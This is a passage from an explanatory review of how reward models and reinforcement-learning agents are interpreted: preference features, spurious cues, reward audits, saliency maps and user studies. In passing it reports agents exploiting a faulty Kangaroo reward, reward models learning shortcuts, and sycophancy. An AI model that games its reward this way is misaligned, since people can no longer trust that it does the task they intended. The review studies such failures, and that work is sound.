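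A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then breaks this difference into features. It compresses the difference into 32 numbers, of which only about four can be non-zero for a typical pair, and is trained to reconstruct the difference from them. Because so few can be non-zero at once, each number tends to represent one recurring kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. GPT-5 reads five pairs for which a number is large and describes what distinguishes the answers. To check the description, a smaller model applies it to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgements correlate significantly with the number.

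Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × z + g × ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count, so the weight b describes the feature's effect at equal length. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the one in the Bradley-Terry model, and a is a constant.

Only the last step, the regression, uses people's choices. It identifies *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which answer people choose. The earlier steps identify what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the features on which the paired answers differ. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, the ratings cannot show whether people prefer secular or traditional values.

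How developers generate the answers therefore limits what they can learn from ratings. The annotators for Community Alignment and for PRISM, another dataset, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. Developers can check how the answers differ before they pay anyone for ratings.

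### What raters preferred

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit posts. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

The features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same comparisons averaged 0.766, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Movva and colleagues calculated that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also kept 84% of the improvement from the full embeddings. The features therefore miss about a third of what a reward model can predict, and neither percentage covers the part of people's choices that the reward model itself fails to predict.

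These are some of the preferences they found, as changes in an answer's predicted chance of winning at equal length:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
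| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps | +17% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

The strongest preference the researchers found in the LMArena dataset was against refusals. They read the pairs in which the refusal feature was largest and saw that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF preferred refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

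To test the effect on safety, the researchers trained a reward model on LMArena votes, then trained it again after reversing the choice in up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature. Accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Accuracy on other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, did not change significantly. A small set of votes was therefore largely responsible for the original model's failure to recognise safe answers. However, reversing votes replaces the voters' preference with the developer's rather than recovering what the voters wanted.

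The sustainability result is correct but can mislead. The researchers read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left. However, a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it. The method embeds only the answers, because including the questions did not improve prediction, so its features cannot directly record whether a topic was relevant.

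Averages also hide disagreement between raters. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 48%, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Fitting a separate weight on this one feature for each annotator improved predictions by up to 1.1 percentage points with 16 conversations per person.

### Reward models with named weights

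These regressions describe the ratings, but a reward model trained on the same ratings may rely on other features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model. They train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal activity halfway through its layers, remove the later layers, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, with weights learned from comparisons. The largest version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any answer.

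The resulting reward has one weight per feature, as in the coffee example, but GPT-4o names the features afterwards from passages that activate them. A feature it described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one about ethical considerations has a positive weight. This interpretability did not reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The best of the other reward models compared scored 72.5 and was about six times as large.

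The features' names are less certain than their weights. For example, one of the passages that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was a stock closing line inviting further questions, so the feature's positive weight may reward polite endings as well as ethics.

Zhang and colleagues tested their features by multiplying the weight of one related to safety. The scores of safe answers to safety questions rose, while other scores barely changed. This shows that the feature is active mainly on those answers. When the reward is a weighted sum, changing a feature's weight changes the score wherever that feature is active, whatever it is called, so testing whether the name is accurate requires changing the text instead.

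### Testing a name by rewriting the answer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests which behaviours affect the scores that ordinary reward models give. A language model compares two answers with different scores and proposes a behaviour that might explain the gap, such as giving a concrete example. It then rewrites the lower-scoring answer to add the behaviour and the higher-scoring one to remove it, changing as little else as possible. If the behaviour drives the score, adding it should raise the lower-scoring answer's score, and removing it should reduce the other's.

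Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, but they were 75% to 79% accurate at predicting which answer the reward model would score higher. An explanation can therefore predict the higher-scoring answer fairly well while naming a feature that doesn't affect the score.

The researchers then trained a smaller language model on explanations that passed. Its explanations passed both tests more often, 38% to 48% of the time. A failed test doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because a rewrite can also damage the answer in other ways. An explanation can also pass because the rewrite improved something else.

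These tests concern the reward model, and the evidence about raters is still correlational. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that their features cause people's choices. Their regression controls for length but otherwise considers each feature separately, so the effect it estimates for one feature may be due to another that accompanies it. They did check some alternative explanations, and found, for example, that LMArena voters' preference for sexual content persisted after accounting for refusals.

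Raters' explanations offer some support. In 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, 60.4% of the annotators' written reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the studies of homes and films showed that people's reasons are only partly accurate. A direct test would be to show raters pairs that differ in only one feature. To test refusals, raters would compare a refusal with an equally safe answer that helps in some other way.

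### Deciding which features are spurious

A feature that predicts people's choices may not make an answer better, in which case developers call it *spurious*. Agreement with the user is hard to classify because whether it improves an answer depends on whether the user is right. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop sycophancy from rising during training, but they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false.

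In *Crome*, a method from Google DeepMind, a language model decides what counts as quality. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have it list the attributes that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. The reward model trains on these pairs as ordinary comparisons. To teach it what to ignore, the researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, since neither answers it. For a tie, the loss is

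loss = −½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when Δ is zero, so training pushes the scores together. If one answer is longer and the reward model gives it extra credit for that, the tie counteracts the credit.

With a language model of 9 billion parameters, Crome raised average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also used neutral pairs reached 82.5%. Crome also beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of changes that should not affect an answer's quality, such as paraphrasing. But when the reward model scored each answer separately, Crome did worse than the earlier method on hard chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

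Crome doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features, but it assumes that true quality depends only on the attributes the language model lists. If raters value brevity and the language model leaves it out, the ties will train the reward model to ignore brevity. The ties on unrelated questions can also train it to ignore differences that matter. An insulting answer and a polite one may both fail to address the question, but few people would consider them equally good.

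*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to separate the two kinds of features without listing the features of either kind. It splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. Training teaches a second network to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and changes that part to make the predictions fail. A third network must be able to reconstruct the original description from the two parts together, so that the non-causal part keeps the information the reward doesn't need.

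On dialogue data, CausalRM predicted 72.3% of choices, against 70.6% for a standard reward model. Its advantage was clearer in a test with a planted feature. During training, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test, they added it to 30% of both. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points for CausalRM and by 11.4 for the standard model.

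It is hard to see why CausalRM should reject the phrase. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right 80% of the time in the altered training data. Training makes the causal part predict people's choices and removes from the non-causal part whatever predicts them, so neither goal separates the phrase from real reasons for those choices. The limit on information may explain much of the result, since an earlier method with such a limit but no split between causal and non-causal parts lost only 4.0 points. CausalRM assumes that whatever it needs to predict the ratings is a real reason for them, so it would also treat a bias that most raters share as a real reason.

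More ratings of the same kind would not remove such a bias. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) builds on an earlier result that a model can keep relying on spurious features even with unlimited comparisons, because those features still predict the winner or accompany features that do. Training on ties between equally good answers can break the link between spurious features and winning, and the paper examines which ties are most worth using. It uses *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the change in an answer's log-probability as that answer's reward.

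The slope of the tie loss is ½ × tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If the scores are almost equal, with Δ = 0.1, the slope is 0.025 and the model learns little from the tie. At Δ = 2 the slope is 0.38, about 15 times as large. The simplest version of the method therefore scores all available ties and keeps those with the largest differences.

The researchers tested this with a small language model on two tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels whose quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age, were correlated with quality in training, but the correlation was reversed in the test. Test accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the other task, the better answer usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4%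 with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

Moya and colleagues made ties by changing the seven irrelevant details of a hotel or deleting the emojis from an answer. They could do this because they had decided in advance what made a hotel or an answer good. With ordinary ratings, someone would have to find an edit that changes only spurious features, a problem they leave open. Selecting the ties with the largest score differences could make a bad edit more harmful. If removing an answer's formatting also made its instructions hard to follow, a good model would score the two versions very differently, so the method would be especially likely to choose that pair and train the model to score them equally.

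## Do the learned features explain why the agent acts as it does?

The explanation "the arm swung wide because distance to the laptop counts for a lot" assumes that the reward model matches what the person cares about, and that the policy responds to the features the reward model weights. The reward model may not match what the person cares about, for example if they neglected the laptop while demonstrating. Even if it does match, the policy may respond to different features.

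### From a weight to a choice

If the reward is a weighted sum, the value of an action is the weights times the feature totals the agent can expect to accumulate after taking it. Writing μ(s, a) for these totals, an agent that maximises its reward prefers action a to action b in state s when

θ·[μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] > 0

A feature's contribution to the choice is therefore its weight times the difference between its totals for the two actions. Suppose the arm can carry the cup around the left or the right side of the table while the only other person in the room sits far away:

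| Feature | Weight | Left route | Right route | Contribution to the left route's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from person | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Distance from laptop | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Distance from the person has ten times the weight but does not affect this choice, because it is the same on both routes. An explanation that ranked features by weight would still put it first.

A feature with no weight in the reward can still determine what an agent does. Suppose a wheeled robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup and loses 1 point per step. A wall with a gap at one end stands in its way. The wall's position has no weight in the reward, and the person may not care about it. If the gap is on the left, setting off to the left takes 4 steps and earns 6 points, while setting off to the right means turning back, which takes 8 steps and earns 2. If someone shifts the wall so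 that the gap is on the right, the two values swap and the robot sets off to the right.

A feature's contribution, unlike its weight, does not depend on the units used to measure the feature. Losey and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1, which makes weights easier to compare. But a feature can still vary a lot in one situation and hardly at all in another, as the distance from the person does here.

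When two features always vary together, even the sign of a learned weight can mislead. If an apple always lies right beside the laptop, so that the arm is equally far from both, weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) on the laptop and apple distances give every path the same reward. Someone reading the last pair would conclude that the person wants the arm close to the apple. The policy may also steer by the apple even if the reward model gives the apple no weight, because training depends on the rewards the policy earns, whichever features it uses to earn them.

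### Auditing the reward

Engineers can examine a reward model before training any agent on it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) did this with neural networks trained to predict the reward in simulated tasks. The networks learned from the true reward values instead of human feedback, so they should have been more accurate than most learned rewards.

In one task, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal block in one of two corners, and receives 1 point for covering it. The reward network takes two pictures of the grid as input, one from before each move and one from after. The researchers calculated how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The output depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. This was odd because an agent standing on the goal hides it, so only the earlier picture shows where the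 goal was. They guessed that the network had instead learned to give 0 points if a goal is visible after the move and 1 point otherwise.

To test the guess, they fed the network handmade pictures. With no goal on the grid, the network gave nearly 1 point. With two goals, it gave about 0, even when the agent had just reached one of them. With many goals, it gave a large negative number.

An agent trained with this faulty reward on a grid with two goals nevertheless did almost as well as one trained with the true reward. The faulty reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The researchers point out that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

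They found another shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari submarine game. The reward network relied mainly on the score display, since it could predict a point from a change in those pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead. Hiding the score in Seaquest made the predicted rewards much noisier, and agents trained on them averaged 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. But the average for agents trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the noisier rewards may not be the main reason for the drop.

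Michaud and colleagues conclude that such audits can identify what a reward model depends on but cannot predict how an agent trained on it will behave. Multiplying every reward by ten greatly changes the model's output but leaves the best policy the same. So does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. But swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the output and can still change the policy completely. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) replaces the handmade pictures with altered trajectories and works with any form of reward function, but it still explains the reward rather than the agent's behavior.

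### The agent that watched its opponent

An agent can take a shortcut even when its reward is exactly right. In the Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

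When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the scores of ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. Maps of what mattered to these agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that they played sensibly.

The agents might have failed with the opponent hidden only because they had never seen a screen without it. Another version of the game avoids this problem by freezing the opponent after it returns the ball. Every object is still visible, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. Agents did worse in this version too.

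The researchers discovered the shortcut with a type of agent called a *SCoBot*, which decides in steps that a person can read. Software first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. Fixed formulas then compute relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. A small network learns by reinforcement to choose actions from these numbers alone, and an algorithm converts it into a decision tree, which then plays the game. In Pong, the branch the researchers followed compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable signal than the ball because the ball flickers.

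A person who sees this in the tree can delete the opponent from the list of objects and retrain the agent. SCoBots retrained this way could play whether or not the opponent was visible. They averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, about the same as SCoBots without human guidance, which averaged 17.2. In Cobo and colleagues' version of Pong, recordings of a human teacher had been enough to rule out the same feature.

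The decision trees also exposed a fault in the reward for the game Kangaroo. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. The researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the new SCoBots completed the level.

This kind of agent needs someone to supply the objects and relations, and in most of the experiments the software read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues note that their object lists cannot yet describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which is the kind of feature that determines actions without having any reward weight. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes policies that people can read directly from readable *surrogates*, which imitate a policy that people cannot read. A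 SCoBot's tree starts as a surrogate for the small network, so although it explains its own moves exactly, it explains the network's moves only to the extent that it copies them.

The problem seen in Pong also occurs in other Atari games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, most of them easier than the original. In one, the agent has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall, with SCoBots losing least, about 20%. People who had practised the original games maintained their performance on many of the variations. A lower score shows that the agent depended on something the researchers had changed, but it may not show what. Stopping the cars, for instance, changes both their speeds and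 where the agent meets them.

### How saliency maps work

A *saliency map* scores how strongly each part of the input influences a network's output. *Gradient* methods calculate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, as in the grid-world audit. *Perturbation* methods blur or cover one region at a time, and *object* methods cover one object at a time. A common perturbation method scores the region around a pixel by

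S = ½ × ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original picture, I′ is the picture with that region blurred, and π lists the network's raw scores for the actions. If blurring the ball changes the scores of two actions from (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.2), the ball's saliency is ½ × (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.2. Repeating this across the screen gives a heat map.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used these maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

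They also object to how the maps are made. Blurring a patch of the screen produces a picture the game could never show, so the network's response to it may reveal little about ordinary play. They therefore used a version of the games that let them change the objects directly, so that the game drew a normal picture of the altered situation. They tested three explanations that seemed natural given the maps, using a gradient method, a perturbation method and an object method.

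In Breakout, a player can score heavily by opening a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. The tunnel was bright on the saliency maps, as one would expect if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers then moved all the bricks sideways, which should have moved the bright area with them. But the tunnel became less salient when they moved it to the left and more salient when they moved it to the right. Mirroring the scene didn't preserve the pattern of saliency either.

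Another concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the score display was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, mostly because it died earlier, so the display influenced its behaviour. But the saliency of the display stayed close to the original pattern, and the size of the change in saliency correlated only weakly with the size of the change in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27).

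In the same game, measurements showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the agent and its saliency, and moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference. People looking at the saliency maps had mistakenly seen nearby enemies as brighter than distant ones, which suggested to them that the agent had learned to watch for enemies close to it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it without further experiments. Their tests covered one learning algorithm and two games. The Breakout result is stronger evidence against the explanation than against the map. If the agent's response to a tunnel depended on where the tunnel was, an accurate map would have changed when the bricks moved.

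### Explaining one action instead of another

Some of these failures may come from measuring the wrong quantity. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) describes a chess position in which White wins material with a bishop move. Removing White's queen makes every move much worse, so earlier methods highlight the queen. But the queen doesn't explain why the bishop move is better than the others. The queen is like the distance from the person in the coffee example, which strongly affects the reward but is the same on both routes.

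Their method, SARFA, starts by converting the values of the actions into shares that add up to one:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value the agent gives to action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions b. The method then alters a feature and calculates Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share. It also calculates K, which is 1 if the relative values of the other actions stay the same and falls towards 0 as they change. The saliency is 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either K or Δp is low.

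Suppose three moves have values of 3, 2 and 1, so the best move has a share of 67%. If removing the queen lowers every value by 2, the shares stay the same, so Δp and the queen's saliency are both zero. If removing a knight lowers only the best move's value by 2, that move's share falls to 21%. Then Δp is 0.45, K is 1 and the knight's saliency is 0.62. A method based only on the value of the chosen move would give both pieces a score of 2.

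Puri and colleagues evaluated SARFA against human judgement. Its maps matched the pieces that chess experts had marked as important better than earlier maps did, and players solved 72% of puzzles with its maps and 57% without any. This shows that the maps help chess players, but it is only indirect evidence about the chess program, which could choose the right move for reasons the experts would not recognise. Removing a piece at least produces another chess position, so it is closer to the tests of Atrey and colleagues than blurring is, although it can change many features of the position at once.

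*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods without relying on human judgement. The researchers first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. If a saliency map describes what the network has learned, this should change the map a great deal. Maps from the blurring method depended little on the output layer, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the action. They became much more sensitive to it when the researchers calculated saliency from the chosen action alone.

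The researchers then covered the whole screen and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, beginning with those that the map scored highest. If the map is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. The area under the resulting curve gives the score. They measured separately how well a map captured the value of the situation and how well it captured the *advantage* of the chosen action, which is how much better it is than the agent's average action. The table shows the advantage scores for SARFA and for random maps, with the covered pixels either black or randomly coloured:

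| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, random colours | Random map, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

With black pixels, SARFA did much better than a random map in every game, but with random colours it did worse in every game. When the researchers changed the way SARFA itself alters the picture, it did well with random colours but fell to about the level of a random map with black pixels. Each version of SARFA seems to measure how the agent reacts to one kind of damage to the screen. No method did well on every measure. The methods that best captured the value of the situation tended to highlight the game's score, which SARFA ignored.

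*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trains a network, VisionMask, to produce the maps, one for each possible action. During training, the agent is shown only the region that a map highlights. Training favours maps for the chosen action that lead the agent to choose it again, and maps for other actions that lead the agent to choose something other than its original action. When the agent is shown only the unhighlighted region instead, it should have no preference among actions. Training also penalises large highlighted regions.

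In Super Mario Bros., the agent chose its original action in 95.9% of cases when it saw only the region VisionMask had highlighted, compared with 16.9% for SARFA. In a driving game, the difference was small (98.1% against 97.6%). This test favours VisionMask because it is trained to produce almost the same result. That training may also lead it to highlight regions that trigger the original action but that the agent didn't rely on when it saw the whole screen.

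Zuo and colleagues also edited individual objects out of the picture. Without a carnivorous plant in front of him, Mario jumped right instead of retreating left. Without the car ahead, a racing agent accelerated, and without the shark behind it, a submarine stopped firing. The results support the explanations, but these are a few chosen examples, and Zuo and colleagues report no success rate for them. In the submarine game, VisionMask had also highlighted the oxygen supply, which the edit did not change.

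### Sharing the credit between features

Altering one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. *Shapley values*, from game theory, address this by averaging the effect of learning a feature's value over every set of other features that might already be known. Beechey and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2023, and their later framework calculates separate values for an agent's choice and its expected score.

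Their road signs show why the result needs careful reading. Suppose the vehicle meets "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles" equally often and follows only the arrow. Without any information, the chance that it turns right is 0.5. Once the arrow is known to point right, the chance is 1. Let v be the chance when only the distance, 10 miles, is known. The credit for the right turn is then

arrow: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − v)]

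distance: ½ × [(v − 0.5) + (1 − 1)]

There are two common ways to calculate v. One fills in the arrow that usually appears with 10 miles, which gives v = 1 and credits the arrow and the distance with 0.25 each. The other fills in a random arrow, which gives v = 0.5 and credits the arrow with 0.5 and the distance with 0. Only the second answer matches what would happen if someone repainted the signs. In Pong, the first method would divide the credit almost equally between the ball and the opponent's paddle even if the agent used only one of them.

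The random approach also has a drawback, because it creates combinations that may never occur, such as an opponent whose paddle is nowhere near the ball. Zuo and colleagues object that the 2023 method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, which is rarely available. Michaud and colleagues found that Shapley values performed poorly on their reward networks.

### Does the agent look where a person would?

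People may be inclined to trust both an agent and its saliency map when the map highlights what a skilled player looks at. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared saliency maps made by blurring with human attention in six Atari games. Agents get into situations that good players avoid, so the researchers trained a network on expert players' recorded eye movements to predict where a person would look in each situation, and compared the maps with those predictions.

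The correlation between the agents' attention maps and human ones was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards. During training, agents whose maps looked more human also scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.81 between similarity and score. But similarity and score both tend to rise as training goes on, so this doesn't show that human-like attention caused the better play.

The similarity also depended on how much the agents valued later rewards. Breakout agents trained to value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones had maps that highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely looked at. People can remember how many lives they have, so they may well use the number without looking at it. Guo and colleagues recognise this and also report a measure that penalises an agent only for missing what people look at.

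None of these comparisons tests faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what drives the agent's decision. A faithful map of an agent that uses a shortcut should look wrong to a person. In Pong, maps that highlighted the ball as well as the paddles looked right, but they hid the shortcut. Even an untrained network's maps somewhat resembled human gaze, because both pick out moving and brightly coloured objects. GABRIL's results showed that training an agent on human gaze can improve its play, but checking the agent's explanation against the same gaze would only test whether the agent had learned to match it.

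Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make better use of saliency maps in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of pictures, and track the totals during training. They acknowledge that the totals alone cannot show whether the agent uses what the map highlights, so they also check them against its behaviour.

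In Breakout, agents trained with four learning algorithms began with similar patterns of attention. Later, DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the values of actions, had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had similar scores, so performance alone would not have revealed the difference. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all of their score, while A2C and PPO were hardly affected. Changing the colours of the wall and the score display, where all the agents had little attention, had no measurable effect on any of them.

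They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing. Agents still gave it some attention. When they could reach only one ball, they mostly went for the one they had given more attention, but sometimes for the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

These maps correctly indicated which agents would fail when the bricks changed colour, a better result than Atrey and colleagues got from their maps. But they supported a more modest claim, about how much different agents depend on the same object on average over many pictures, not what an agent was aiming at in a particular moment. The colour test shows that DQN agents depended on how the bricks looked, but it does not show whether they used the bricks' positions to plan their shots.

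### Explanations borrowed from people

An explanation can also come from people's own words. In *Rationalization* (2018) and *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan and colleagues had people explain their moves aloud while playing Frogger. They trained a network to translate a game situation and an action into the kind of remark a player would make. When an agent later made a move, the network produced a remark for it, for example that the agent was waiting for a gap between the cars.

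Ehsan and colleagues describe their network as explaining a move as though a person had made it, not as reporting the agent's own computation. The network works from the situation and the action, so two agents that make the same move in the same situation would get the same explanation, even if one was responding to the cars and the other to the score display. A similar network trained on Pong players' remarks would probably describe every good return as moving to meet the ball, even when the agent was following its opponent's paddle.

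The players' remarks may also be inaccurate, since some people notice little about what causes their choices. Even an accurate remark describes the player and may not apply to the agent. To find out whether it does, someone would have to change the feature it mentions, for example by closing the gap between the cars, and see whether the agent moves differently.

### Testing a claim of relevance

The same kind of test applies to the arm that swings wide around the laptop. Suppose an apple lay beside the laptop throughout training, and an engineer now removes one object at a time. Four different policies would all have produced the wide swing, but they respond differently:

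| What the policy does | Laptop removed | Apple removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the laptop | straight | wide | straight |
| Avoids the apple | wide | straight | straight |
| Swings wide if either object is there | wide | wide | straight |
| Always swings wide | wide | wide | wide |

Removing only the laptop would not distinguish the last three policies. An engineer who saw no change might conclude that the laptop was irrelevant, even though the laptop alone is enough to make the third policy swing wide. Correlated features therefore need testing together as well as separately.

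The altered scene should also be one that could occur. A robot will ordinarily see tables without laptops, so removing the laptop is a better test than covering it with a grey blur, where a strange reaction would prove little. If the arm's path stays the same, the engineer can check whether the robot's preference for that path over the next best one has weakened, which is what SARFA tries to measure. Changes to objects that the explanation leaves out, such as a fork at the far end of the table, should make no difference. The engineer should write down the expected result beforehand, since people can find a plausible story for almost any map afterwards.

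Passing these tests with the laptop in one position doesn't show that the arm avoids laptops in general. The tunnel in Breakout was salient in one place and less so in another, so the engineer needs to repeat the tests with the laptop in different places and with agents from separate training runs.

To test whether the explanation also holds for the reward, the engineer would remove the laptop from the reward model's input, train a new policy and compare its paths with the old ones. A change in the predicted reward alone would not be enough, as the two-goal grid showed. To test whether the explanation holds for the person, the engineer could, for instance, offer them two paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop. If the person is indifferent, the laptop may still be the reason the arm swung wide, but the arm has learned to use a feature that doesn't matter to the person.

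## Do explanations in terms of features help people judge and correct an agent?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Someone who learns that a robot arm swung wide because of a laptop may not know what the arm will do on a different table, or how to stop the detour.

An explanation might help a person predict the agent, correct it or trust it to the right degree. To measure prediction, researchers show people a new situation, ask what the agent will do and compare the answers with what it does. Some ask about the agent's priorities instead, as in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), where people ranked the parts of an agent's reward by how much it seemed to prioritize them. To measure correction, researchers let people give feedback and check whether the agent then earns more of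 the true reward or predicts the person's choices better. To measure trust, they let people choose between relying on the agent and doing the task themselves. People should rely on an agent only when it does the task well, so frequent reliance is not in itself a good result.

Many studies also ask people how clear or satisfying they found an explanation. These ratings measure none of the three.

### Telling people the reward

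The simplest explanation is the reward itself. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining rewards and found that direct information about the reward worked well for both simple and complex rewards. When rewards had more features, people understood them less well and found them more tiring to work with. Complete or nearly complete information was also associated with a higher workload. Grouping related features into broader ones was the next most effective approach, and in complex settings it was associated with a lower workload.

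Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured this trade-off in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1. The explanation was a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions and gave each region a single value. Some maps matched the true rewards closely, while others grouped the squares in ways that had little to do with the reward.

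The researchers scored people's understanding in two ways. For the first, people ranked features by importance, and the researchers broke the ranking down into pairwise comparisons:

ranking score = (comparisons in both the true and the person's ranking) / (comparisons in either)

If the true order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B, the two rankings agree that A beats B and that A beats C. Each also contains one comparison that the other lacks, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. For the second, people drew the best path they could find:

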